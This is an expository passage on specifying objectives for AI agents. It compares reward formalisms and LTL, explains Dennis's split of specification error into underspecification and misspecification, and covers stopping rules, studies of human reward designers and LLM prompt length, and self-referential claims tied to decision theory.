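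The tool's developers tested it on seven tasks in which a simulated robot had 40 steps to visit up to five places while avoiding an obstacle. They report success rates of at least 97% on every task, although on the two longest only four of five training runs came close to 100%. Two rival methods, whose policies did not depend on which places the robot had already visited, did poorly on the three longest tasks.

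The partial credit never reverses the order of two runs, so the best policy stays the best in an environment without chance, but not necessarily in one with it. A policy that usually passes the building by a wide margin but occasionally hits it may earn more on average than one that always passes narrowly, even though the second is more likely to satisfy the sentence. So even if the designer writes a correct sentence, translating it into rewards may introduce some specification error.

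A *reward machine* is a similar device that the designer writes directly. It is a small machine that changes state during the run and gives different rewards in different states. For the lifts, it moves to "took A" or "took B" in the morning and gives a reward of 1 in the afternoon if the robot takes the other lift. The planner can treat the state of the world and the state of the machine together as one state, which makes the reward Markov again.

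With these three languages, a designer can run the test on a few rankings that a robot's owner might want:

| Ranking of policies | Markov reward | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using each lift once is better than using one lift twice | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dry eight-move route is better than a dry ten-move route, which is better than a wet route | Yes | Yes | No |
| On an endless patrol, a higher chance of never entering the wet cell is better | No | No | Yes |
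| Reaching the kitchen with a probability of at least 0.5 is good, and anything above that is no better | No | No | No |

LTL fails on the three routes because each route simply satisfies a sentence or doesn't, so there are only two possible scores.

The endless patrol has the opposite problem. If a policy has any chance of entering the wet cell on each round, even one in a million, it will eventually enter, so its chance of never entering is zero. Only a policy with no chance of entering scores 1. With discounted rewards, including those from a reward machine, a tiny change in the policy can change the total only slightly, so the score cannot jump between 1 and 0 like this.

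### Seventeen formalisms compared

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formalisms in this way. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

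Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more. But reward machines, LTL and three other formalisms form a group that nobody can put in order, because each of the five can express a ranking that none of the other four can. The other three are:

- *Limit-average rewards*, which score a policy by its average reward per step in the long run. They can produce sudden jumps, as LTL can, and also rank three or more routes. But they ignore anything that happens only at the beginning, such as a robot spilling one coffee on its first day.
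- *Outer nonlinear Markov rewards*, which apply a function to a policy's expected total. The function can be a threshold, so this formalism covers the kitchen example.
- *Regularized rewards*, which add a bonus or a charge that depends on how the agent distributes its choices. With a bonus for randomness, playing rock, paper and scissors equally often can be the only optimal policy.

The formalism at the top has the designer write out the complete ranking of policies. It can express any ranking by definition, much as listing all eight moves can specify any route on the grid. The two formalisms directly below it cannot replace each other. In one, the designer gives each policy any number, which makes it possible to distinguish between policies that differ only in states the agent never visits. In the other, the designer keeps several rewards separate and ranks the lists of their expected totals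 in any way. This can express "safety first, and speed only to break ties" in cases where no assignment of a single number to each policy can.

Some of this extra expressiveness would be of little use to a designer. For example, Subramani and colleagues prove that applying an arbitrary function to a run's total reward can express any scoring of runs. Their proof uses rewards that give every run a different total, and the function then looks up the score for that total, so the designer would have to fill in a table with a score for every run. Multi-objective rewards likewise reach their full expressiveness only with a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 functions for the 25-cell grid.

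The comparison considers only policies that depend on the current state, and it does not measure how hard the formalisms are to optimize. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive ones are tractable in general. Their results are most useful for ruling a language out. If a domain requires both fine distinctions between routes and absolute prohibitions that apply throughout an endless patrol, neither a reward machine nor LTL is enough by itself.

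### The price of sentences about forever

An optimizer often has to learn the transition probabilities by trial and error. Good learning algorithms exist for discounted rewards, so researchers often translate a logical sentence into a reward. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* shows that this translation cannot always work, even for a sentence as simple as "eventually reach the goal."

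Suppose the agent has two options. The first reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.5 and otherwise traps the agent forever. The second has a 1% chance of success at each step, and the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. The second option is best for the sentence because it reaches the goal with certainty. But with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth 0.5 and the second only

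0.01 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.09.

Raising the discount factor to 0.999 fixes the problem by making the second option worth 0.91. But its value falls back to 0.09 if the chance of success at each step is only one in 10,000. The paper proves that for any discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are transition probabilities for which the policy that maximizes the reward is wrong for the sentence.

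Limit-average rewards avoid this difficulty for reaching a goal or staying safe. For example, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step from the moment the agent reaches the goal. The expected long-run average reward then equals the probability of reaching the goal. But limit-average rewards fail for "visit the charging station again and again, forever." A run satisfies this instruction however rare its visits are, as long as they never stop. The paper proves that no single finite-memory machine with average rewards, whose only input is whether the agent is at the station, leads to the right policy in every environment.

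Without a translation, an algorithm would have to learn directly from the sentence. The usual standard for such algorithms is a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct"), which limits how many times the algorithm may return a policy that is more than slightly worse than the best. It must be possible to calculate this limit from the number of states and actions, the length of the specification and the desired accuracy. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications* proves that none exist for staying safe or for reaching a goal, and cites work from around the same time that extends the result to every LTL sentence whose truth cannot always be determined within some fixed number of steps.

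For example, a robot on an endless patrol might have to choose between a perfectly safe action and one that causes an accident once in a million steps. The second action is certain to cause an accident eventually, so the robot has to tell the two apart, which takes on the order of a million tries. If the accident happens once in a billion steps, it takes about a billion. A fixed limit on the number of tries cannot cover all such cases, because the limit does not depend on the probability of an accident.

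A deadline removes this problem. Over 40 steps, as in the SPECTRL experiments, an action with a one-in-a-million risk adds at most 0.004% to the chance of an accident, so an algorithm can ignore it and still be approximately right. Some algorithms also offer guarantees if the designer supplies certain facts about the transition probabilities. Either way, the designer has to add something the original sentence left out. A deadline is probably the easier choice for most robots, since few have to work forever.

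### What the sentences refer to

Even with the same logic, two languages can express different tasks if their sentences refer to different things. Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, study robots that cannot see their own state directly. A complete record of such a robot's run contains its states, actions and observations. Sentences may refer to the states, to the actions and observations, or to the robot's knowledge, which is the set of states it could be in given what it has done and observed.

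A task can be treated as the set of complete records that count as success. A designer can test whether a language can express the task by deleting from every record whatever the language's sentences cannot refer to. If a successful record and an unsuccessful one become identical, no sentence in the language can distinguish them, whatever logic the designer uses.

In one of their examples, a robot starts in one of two opposite corners of a symmetrical environment and doesn't know which. Some cells are lit and others are dark. The robot's light sensor is always correct when it reports "light" or "dark", but it may report "indeterminate" in any cell. The robot's task is to find out which side it is on, and one reading of "light" or "dark" is enough.

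Sentences about observations can express this task ("eventually observe light or dark"), and so can sentences about knowledge ("eventually, only one state is possible"). Sentences about states cannot, because the robot may pass through the same cells twice and get a clear reading only the first time, so two records with identical states can have different outcomes.

Visiting a particular cell repeatedly is easy to express in terms of states. Suppose the cell is on one side of the environment and the sensor always reports "indeterminate". The same moves take the robot to the cell if it starts in one corner and to the cell's mirror image if it starts in the other, so sentences about actions and observations cannot distinguish success from failure. A sensor that detects the goal would make this distinction possible. Adding a sensor can therefore extend what the designer can specify as well as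 what the robot can do.

A language that can refer to what a robot knows can also express distinctions that are easy to miss. Sakçak and colleagues point out that a designer who wants a robot to work out where it is could mean that it should "eventually always" know its position, or "always eventually" know it. A robot that keeps getting lost and then working out its position again satisfies only the second.

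The same test applies to the two lifts, where the state is just the time of day. Every run has the same states, morning and then afternoon. A designer whose sentences refer only to states therefore cannot ask the robot to use each lift once, even in temporal logic. The designer has to refer to the robot's actions or include the lift it took in the state.

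## Deciding what to leave out and when to stop

In the example of the car whose brakes fail on a hill above a cliff, the driver should steer into the first wall at any speed. Dennis points out that adding more detail here brings no benefit and could introduce a mistake.

An agent driving a car toward a cliff needs to be told whether the brakes work, because otherwise it has to assume. It may go over the cliff if it assumes that they work, or drive a sound car into a wall if it assumes that they have failed. Telling the agent falsely that the car will stop in time is also disastrous. For each fact, then, the designer needs to know how much harm could result from leaving it out or getting it wrong.

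### Splitting the error in two

To separate these costs, Dennis introduces the *corrected specification*, written P⊥. It has claims about the same features as the written specification P, but with every false value replaced by the true one. It adds nothing that P left out. If π⊥ is the policy that the optimizer returns for P⊥, the two parts of the specification error are

- underspecification error: USE = E[U(π*, θ)] − E[U(π⊥, θ)]
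- misspecification error: MSE = E[U(π⊥, θ)] − E[U(π_P, θ)].

When we add them, the middle term cancels and leaves the whole specification error.

For example, a designer describes two rounds of the betting game, each with a prize of 10 and a safe reward of 9. In the first round, p is 0.7, but the designer writes 0.95. In the second, p is 0.95, and the designer writes nothing, so the optimizer treats all values of p as equally likely and plays safe.

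| Policy based on | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true task | 9 | 9.5 | 18.5 |
| The corrected specification | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| The written specification | 7 | 9 | 16 |

The omission costs 0.5 and the false claim costs 2, for a specification error of 2.5.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses "misspecification" more broadly, for any mistake the designer makes in implementing the task specification, including in the choice of training environment and learning algorithm. An omission can count as misspecification in this sense, but not in Dennis's.

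### When a false claim helps

Underspecification error and specification error as a whole are never negative, but misspecification error can be, because a false claim may make up for information the specification leaves out.

Suppose the courier robot has to hand over a parcel before a van leaves at 10:00. The trip takes ten minutes, plus five minutes of waiting for the lift. The designer forgets to mention the lift and mistakenly writes that the van leaves at 9:55. The optimizer sends the robot off as late as it can, at 9:45, and the robot reaches the van just in time. Correcting only the departure time would make things worse, because the robot would leave at 9:50 and miss the van. If the delivery is worth 10, the underspecification error is 10 and the misspecification error is −10, so the specification error is zero.

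This happens in investing. A portfolio optimizer uses estimates of how risky different stocks are, and it may recommend large short positions, which are bets that a stock will fall. Earlier research had argued that the truly best portfolios would contain extreme short positions, so a rule against them should do harm. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explain why the rule can reduce the risk of a portfolio calculated from estimates, even when the rule is wrong.

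A false claim can also make up for a weakness in the optimizer. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) explains that an agent with limited reasoning ability may do better if it pursues a reward other than the true one. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues study an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Many learning algorithms learn this task faster if the agent is also rewarded for not being thirsty, although the designer doesn't care about thirst.

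This kind of help depends on the optimizer. Booth and colleagues tested one reward function 1,000 times with each of two discount factors. Agents spent an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 training steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, compared with 5,000 to 20,000 when it was 0.99. A designer who relies on a helpful falsehood has to recheck it whenever the optimizer changes.

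### What a claim is worth

Dennis measures the usefulness of a claim by its *specification value*. Let Value(X) be the designer's expected utility on the true task when the optimizer receives the claims X, and let ∅ stand for no claims at all. Then

SV(X) = Value(X) − Value(∅).

The *value of information* in decision theory is a different measure. It is the average benefit of learning something, calculated before one knows the answer, so it requires a prior probability for every possible answer. To use it, a designer would first have to write down a prior over all possible tasks, which raises the same problem of deciding what to include. Dennis avoids this regress by using the true distribution and assuming the designer knows it.

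He still relies on some prior assumptions, though, because Value(∅) depends on how the optimizer fills gaps when it has no claims. A true claim can even have a negative value. If the optimizer assumed that vans leave at 9:55, the robot would catch the van by default, and telling the optimizer the correct time would be worth −10.

Dennis illustrates specification value with tests of two true-or-false questions, in which the agent guesses any answer it hasn't received. In the first test, the first question is worth 10 points and the second 3. In the second test, the agent gets 10 points if at least one answer is right. In the third, it gets 10 points only if both are right. These are the expected scores:

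| | No answers given | First answer given | Second answer given | Both given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: separate points | 6.5 | 11.5 | 8 | 13 |
| Test 2: either is enough | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test 3: both needed | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In the first test, the answers are worth 5 and 1.5 separately and 6.5 together, so the designer can consider each by itself. In the second, each answer is worth 2.5 alone, but together they are still worth only 2.5. In the third, each is worth 2.5 alone, but together they are worth 7.5.

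The *relative specification value* of a claim is what it adds to the claims already made. Once the agent has one answer, the other adds nothing in the second test and 5 points in the third. Underspecification error is the relative specification value of adding every remaining true claim to the corrected specification.

Dennis calls the interaction between two claims their *entangled specification value*. It equals the sum of their separate values minus their value together, and is 0, 2.5 and −2.5 in the three tests. He splits it into *shared* value minus *distributed* value. The shared value is what the agent gains from learning that at least one of the claims is true, without learning which. The distributed value is how much more one claim adds when the agent already knows the other than when it knows only that at least one of them is true.

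| | Shared | Distributed | Entangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 2.17 | 2.17 | 0 |
| Test 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Test 3 | 0.83 | 3.33 | −2.5 |

Suppose the correct answer to both questions in the third test is "true". Learning that at least one answer is "true" leaves three equally likely combinations. An agent that answers "true" to both questions is completely right in one of the three, so its expected score rises from 2.5 to 3.33, a gain of 0.83.

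Dennis draws these quantities as overlapping circles, as in diagrams of entropy and mutual information. The picture is useful for the second test, but no drawn overlap can have an area of −2.5. The first test is awkward too, because its answers have a shared value of 2.17 even though neither affects what the other is worth. The entangled value is probably the only one of the three that matters to a designer.

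Interactions between answers matter most when a designer tries to shorten a specification. In the second test, removing either answer alone doesn't lower the score, so a designer who checks them one at a time may conclude that both are useless, remove them and lose 2.5 points. In the third test, a designer who adds one answer and sees a small improvement may stop before adding the next, which would have raised the score by 5 points.

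### How claims interact

Whether two pieces of information overlap depends on the decision. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) gives the example of two weather observations, which may replace each other for one decision but be useful only together for another.

It also depends on what the agent already believes. *All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) shows this with a bet on three possible conditions.

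| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Safe action | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The agent can consult two reports, one on whether condition 1 holds and one on whether condition 2 holds. Each is correct three times out of four. If the agent assigns conditions 1 and 2 a probability of 5/12 each, either report alone is worth 2.5. After reading one, the agent gains only 0.09 from the other, because both help with the same choice between actions 1 and 2.

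Now suppose the agent starts out fairly sure of condition 3, with probabilities of 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11 for conditions 1, 2 and 3. The first report is worth nothing by itself, because the agent plays safe whatever the result. The second is worth 0.068 alone and 0.085 after the first. Its value rises because, if the first report is evidence against condition 1, the agent's remaining doubt is mostly about condition 2, where the second report can help.

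Shah and colleagues prove that a source that could not change the agent's decision by itself never lowers the value of another source, and may raise it. Their theorem concerns the ordinary value of information, which is averaged over what the agent might learn, so it does not carry over directly to specification value. But it gives designers a reason not to discard a claim just because the claim changes nothing by itself.

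Outcomes can also overlap because one causes another. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), the designer lists measurable outcomes and draws an arrow from each one to the outcomes it causes. An outcome is *covered* if the designer includes it in the reward, or if it has causes in the diagram and all of them are covered. The designer then looks for the least burdensome selection that covers every outcome of interest.

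For the courier robot, high speed and wet floors might cause slips, and slips might cause spilled coffee and late deliveries. Measuring spills takes 5 units of effort, lateness 1, slips 4, speed 1 and wetness 2. Including spills and lateness therefore takes 6 units. Including slips covers both and takes 4. Including speed and wetness takes 3, and covers slips and therefore spills and lateness. In a large diagram, a computer can quickly find the selection that takes the least effort, because the task is equivalent to a standard problem about cutting a network in two.

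The method depends on an accurate diagram. If people also bump into the robot and spill the coffee, speed and wetness no longer account for every spill. The method is also limited because the reward is a weighted sum of the selected outcomes. If the robot slips only when it is moving fast on a wet floor, no weighted sum of speed and wetness gives the number of slips, so the designer has to add a term for the combination.

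### How much a small mistake costs

Dennis compares two versions of the betting game to explain when a wrong value of p does harm. Without the safe action, the best guess changes at p = 0.5. If p is 0.51 and the designer writes 0.49, the agent makes the wrong guess. With the safe action, the same mistake does no harm because the agent plays safe either way.

When each action is plotted by its payoffs, the frontier without the safe action is a straight edge from (10, 0) to (0, 10). A slight tilt of the sliding line moves its last point of contact from one end of this edge to the other. The safe action adds a corner at (9, 9), which prevents this. Dennis observes more generally that a more sharply bent frontier makes small mistakes less harmful.

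A change of action isn't always expensive, however. Without the safe action, the wrong guess loses |2p − 1| × 10 on average, which is only 0.2 when p is 0.51. The safe action also moves the sensitive places instead of removing them:

| True p | Written p | Loss without the safe action | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

There is a general limit on the loss. Let w be the true probabilities and w′ the written ones, and let u* and u′ be the payoffs of the best policies for each. The loss is w · (u* − u′). Since the second policy is best for w′, we know that w′ · (u* − u′) ≤ 0. Subtracting this gives

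loss ≤ (w − w′) · (u* − u′).

So the loss is at most the error in the probabilities multiplied by the differences in payoffs. In the game without the safe action, an error of 0.01 in p causes a loss of at most 0.2. A small error can cause a large loss only if the payoffs are far apart, as they are for the car. If the payoff is −1 for hitting the wall and −10,000 for going over the cliff, a designer who writes that the brakes cannot fail, when they fail with probability 0.01, loses 100 − 1 = 99 on average.

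This limit applies when the optimizer uses the written numbers directly. It doesn't cover a system that first has to infer what the designer wants. For example, a program that learns a reward from human behavior needs a model of how people choose. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in that model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions about human behavior, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In the paper's experiments, the reward error consistently decreased as the model of human behavior became more accurate.

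### The stopping rule

To find out how long a specification should be, Dennis simulates a designer who faces many independent rounds of the betting game. The optimizer has each round's payoffs but not its p. The designer may describe n of the rounds and picks those where a description helps most. Each number the designer writes contains a random error, and Dennis changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

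A version with five rounds is small enough to work out by hand. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the designer doesn't mention p, the optimizer plays safe in all five rounds.

| Round | Prize | Safe reward | True p | Average loss if p is left out | Average loss if the designer states p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 0.95 | 35 | 3.6 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 0.9 | 10 | 2.4 |
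| C | 10 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| D | 10 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| E | 50 | 35 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.2 |

If the designer describes the rounds in this order, the two errors change as follows:

| Rounds described | Underspecification error | Misspecification error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 0 | 45.5 |
| A | 10.5 | 3.6 | 14.1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| A to C | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| A to D | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
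| A to E | 0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The total falls steeply, levels off and rises again, as in Dennis's simulation. In rounds D and E, the agent does the right thing by default, so a description can only do harm. Dennis advises stopping when the next claim is likely to add more misspecification error than it removes in underspecification error. He compares this to the bias-variance trade-off in statistics, where a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and one with too many fits the noise.

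Dennis expects the riskiest claims to be about rounds with a small prize, a high safe reward and a p near 0.5, because he thinks the frontier is nearly straight there. That contradicts his own analysis, in which a high safe reward bends the frontier sharply. Round D fits his description, and stating its p loses only 4% of the prize. In round E, where the safe reward is 70% of the prize, stating p loses 8%. Describing either round is still a mistake, because it gains nothing.

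The stopping rule works well here because the rounds are independent, but it can fail when claims are useful only together. Suppose a test gives 10 points only if all five answers are right, and any answer not supplied is guessed with even odds. Supplying the first answer raises the expected score by 0.31, and supplying the last raises it by 5. If each claim supplies one answer but is also expected to lose 1 point, a designer who weighs one claim at a time never starts, although all five together gain 9.7 points and lose 5. Dennis notes that neither kind of error has to keep rising or keep falling as claims are added, so a designer should also consider adding claims in groups.

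The simulated designer has to use the true values of p to choose the right rounds, but it then makes mistakes when it writes those values down. The simulation therefore models only transcription errors. A designer with mistaken beliefs about p would also misjudge which claims are worth making.

The optimizer assumes every number is correct. If it had a correct model of the designer's errors and of how common each value of p is, it could treat a written 0.95 as evidence that p is probably high. Extra claims would then never hurt on average, because the optimizer could ignore them. *Inverse reward design*, a method Booth and colleagues discuss, follows this approach by treating a written reward function as evidence of what the designer intended.

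### Evidence from people and language models

Dennis tried the stopping model only on simulated designers. Booth and colleagues studied 30 real designers, all trained in reinforcement learning, who each had about an hour to write a reward function for the grid with food and water. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger, and 0 otherwise, expresses the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties, and 53% of all participants ended up with a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water.

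Many participants made the same mistake, whereas the errors in Dennis's model are random. Most (83%) rated how good each condition was without working out what the ratings would add up to over time. One of them gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these numbers, the agent's best strategy is to stay at the water forever, earning 0.3 per step, and never eat, even though the ranking sounds sensible. Mistakes that so many people share don't cancel out, and may be harder to guard against than Dennis's model suggests.

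Long specifications have another drawback with language models, which may overlook some of the claims even when all are true. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding travelers about visas, for each of three tasks. In 41.1% of cases, the models met a requirement at least 98% of the time even when the prompt left it out. When the prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller Llama model.

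They then had a program search for the best subset of requirements to state. Stating only that subset raised the average score across all the requirements, stated or not, by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But leaving requirements to the model's defaults is fragile. When the model changed to a newer version, large drops were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

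Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer work finds the same problem with longer lists. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. The share of essays that followed every rule had fallen to its lowest level by 80 rules. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that follows each rule 99% of the time would follow all 80 only 45% of the time. But the share that followed all five of the rules included in every list fell in the same way, so the added rules did interfere with those five. However, *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often brings the share of responses that follow every rule back to 90–100%.

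Some claims are of little use because the agent can find the information itself. Programmers often write a file of background notes for coding agents. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four such agents and found that these files always made the work longer and more expensive. Files written by developers raised the success rate slightly and files written by language models lowered it slightly, but neither difference was statistically significant. The paper recommends including only specific instructions that the agent couldn't get from the code.

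Other omissions are much more harmful. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed or blurred different parts of a task description and compared the results with those for the full description. Without a clear goal, the completion rate fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask for what they needed. Without clear context, agents used 66,600 more tokens on average and were no more successful. Without clear constraints, they completed almost as many tasks, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. A designer who checks only whether the agent finished may therefore never notice that a constraint is missing.

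## Telling the agent how it will fare instead of describing the world

The claims in a specification have so far described facts about the world, such as the value of p or the time a van leaves. A designer can also tell the agent how it will do, with a sentence like "you will not be able to fix this engine." Dennis calls this a *self-referential claim*. Its truth depends on the agent's policy as well as on the world, so he represents it as a set of pairs, each with a policy and a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. The claim is true if the agent's policy and the true distribution are one of these pairs.

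Ordinary probabilistic languages have no sentences that tell the agent how it will fare. The designer states a *prior*, the probabilities that the agent starts with, and the agent works out its chances of success from them. The designer can therefore correct an overconfident agent only by changing what it believes about the world.

### Fixing an engine

In Dennis's main example, an agent's car breaks down next to a junkyard on the way to an important event. The agent has time to try one repair, or it can pay 5 to a mechanic who is certain to succeed. A working engine is worth 25, so hiring the mechanic nets 20. Trying a repair is better only if its chance of working is more than 80%.

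Exactly one of six things is wrong with the engine. The agent is 90% sure that there is water in the fuel, but in fact the timing of the spark is off. The designer could correct the agent with one true fact at a time:

| What the agent has learned | Fault it now suspects | Probability | Value of trying that repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Water in the fuel | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| No water in the fuel | Blocked air intake | 0.9 | 22.5 |
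| Air intake is clear too | Hole in the cylinder | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| No hole either | Worn piston rings | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| Rings are fine too | Spark plug or timing | 0.5 each | 12.5 |

The agent goes to the mechanic only after learning four facts. A real engine has many more parts, and the agent may make a new plan after every correction. Advice about the stock market has the same problem. Some traders consistently beat the market, so "Nobody can beat the market" is short but false.

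The designer could instead make one claim: "If you try a repair yourself, it has at most an even chance of working." Any repair the agent considers is then worth at most 12.5, so the agent pays the mechanic. The claim has to cover what the agent does after hearing it. If it covered only the original plan, the agent would rule out water, become 90% sure of a blocked air intake and try that repair.

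The exact wording matters too. Dennis's formula limits the agent's overall chance of fixing the engine to one half. An agent that can toss a coin could satisfy the formula and still believe the water repair works, by tossing the coin to choose between the mechanic and the water repair. It would expect to get 21.25, which is more than it would expect from always choosing the mechanic. Adding "if you try" rules this out.

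The example makes the alternatives look longer than they are. A designer who knows that the timing is off could tell the agent so, and the agent would earn 25, whereas the self-referential claim leaves an underspecification error of 5. "Pay the mechanic" would also be short, but it would be bad advice if the mechanic charged 20 and the agent really had an even chance of success. The self-referential claim is most useful to a designer who knows that the agent tends to fail but not why, and who wants to leave the decision to the agent.

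### Assuming the worst

In chess, the unknown part of the world is how the opponent plays. A designer could model the opponent simply, for example as a player who looks two moves ahead. The optimizer would then return a policy that beats this model, perhaps with traps that a better player would see. As Dennis points out, any simple model of the opponent plays imperfectly, so the agent doesn't have to play perfectly either. The instruction "Play as if the opponent were perfect" is shorter than such a model, and a policy that can withstand a perfect opponent can withstand any opponent. A small drawback is that the agent may settle for a draw against a beginner when a trap would have won.

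Under this *worst-case* objective, the optimizer looks for the policy π whose lowest utility U(π, θ) over all parameter values θ is highest. Dennis reads it as the claim "the world is one of the worst for your policy." In the bet, an agent that believes this expects any guess to be wrong, so it takes the safe 9 even though the designer never mentioned p.

Worst-case objectives can also lead to absurd choices. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, note that the worst world may be one where every reward is zero, whatever the agent does. They therefore judge a policy by its regret, the loss compared with the best policy for the same world. A *minimax-regret* objective selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. An example from Dennis shows the difference:

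| | World 1 | World 2 | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The worst-case objective selects A to avoid losing 1. Minimax regret selects B.

Dennis reads minimax regret as the claim that the policy is likely to incur a high loss. He formalizes this by letting the probabilities of the worlds depend on the policy being considered, so that a policy's expected utility falls as its largest regret rises. In this example, an agent considering B can give world 1 a probability of 100/101, which makes B worth 99, or 100 minus its largest regret of 1. A is worth 0 whatever the probabilities, which is 100 minus its largest regret of 100. Maximizing expected utility in the ordinary way then selects the minimax-regret policy, which here is B.

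Dennis proves that this device can reproduce almost any ranking of a finite set of deterministic policies. The main condition is that the ranking never places one policy above another if the first policy's best outcome is worse than the second's worst. Because the device is this flexible, being able to write an objective with it is little reason to favor that objective.

### If the agent considers another plan

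Suppose the agent has heard that it will fail, and it considers a different plan. Does the claim apply to the new plan too? Dennis defines two readings:

- On the *agent-referential* reading, the claim is about the agent, so it would still hold if the agent changed its policy.
- On the *strategy-referential* reading, the claim is about the policy that the agent actually adopts. When the agent imagines a different policy, the world stays the same, and the claim may no longer hold. ("Strategy" is Dennis's word for a policy.)

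The *twin prisoner's dilemma* shows why this matters. Two players each cooperate or defect, and the agent's payoffs are as follows:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The designer claims that "the other player will do the same as you." On the agent-referential reading, the agent compares cooperating together, worth 2, with defecting together, worth 1, and cooperates. On the strategy-referential reading, the other player's move is fixed, so the agent defects because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever that move is. The claim turns out true in both cases. Dennis suggests that the agent-referential reading suits an opponent running the same program as the agent, while the strategy-referential reading suits a move written on a chalkboard long ago that happens to match.

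The agent-referential reading corresponds to *evidential decision theory*, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. The strategy-referential reading corresponds to *causal decision theory*, in which an agent considers only what its choice would cause. These two theories of rational choice usually disagree only in strange cases involving copies or near-perfect predictors.

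Self-referential claims extend the disagreement to ordinary situations. The agent's plan and the engine's fault are unrelated at first, but together they determine whether the repair works. Once the agent knows that its repair will fail, its plan becomes evidence about the fault. For example, if it plans to drain water from the fuel and knows this won't help, it can infer that water isn't the problem.

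Some claims of this kind become true because the agents believe them. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that if both players believe they will reach the same decision, they will act on this belief and do so. The paper describes causal decision theory as accepting a different self-fulfilling belief, that the other player will choose as if the two decisions were independent.

### When a consistent belief exists

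The agent-referential reading is easy to apply. For each policy, the agent rules out the worlds that contradict the claim and calculates the policy's expected utility in the rest. The strategy-referential reading is circular, because the agent's belief depends on its policy and its policy depends on its belief. Dennis proves that, with finitely many actions and parameter values, there is always a belief that fits the claim together with a policy that is optimal for that belief, provided that the claim meets two conditions:

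- At least one world fits the claim for every policy. "You will take action 1" fails this condition, because the agent can make it false by taking another action.
- The claim is *closed*. If it holds for a series of policies and worlds that approach a limit, it also holds at the limit.

The proof closely follows John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium. For example, suppose the agent faces the bet without its safe action and is told that the world is one of the worst for its policy. If it plans action 1, it has to believe it is in world 2, so it switches to action 2, and then it has to believe it is in world 1. Its policy and belief are consistent only if it chooses between the actions by a fair coin toss and p is 0.5.

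Even when a consistent combination exists, an agent may never reach it. When p is 0.5, every policy ties, so an optimizer that always breaks ties in favor of action 1 never returns the coin toss. The agent's prior can also prevent it from reaching a consistent combination, as Dennis shows with a guessing game. The same happens in the engine example. If the agent plans to pay the mechanic, a claim about its own repairs rules out nothing, so it is still 90% sure that water is the fault and plans that repair instead. Once it plans that repair, the claim rules out water, so it plans a different one. Paying would be consistent with real uncertainty about the fault, but the claim never makes this agent that uncertain.

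Contradictory claims can also each be self-fulfilling. In another of Dennis's examples, an investor is undecided between a risky and a safe option in a market that is equally likely to go up or down. One claim favors the risky option and the other the safe one. The investor follows whichever claim it hears, which makes that claim true.

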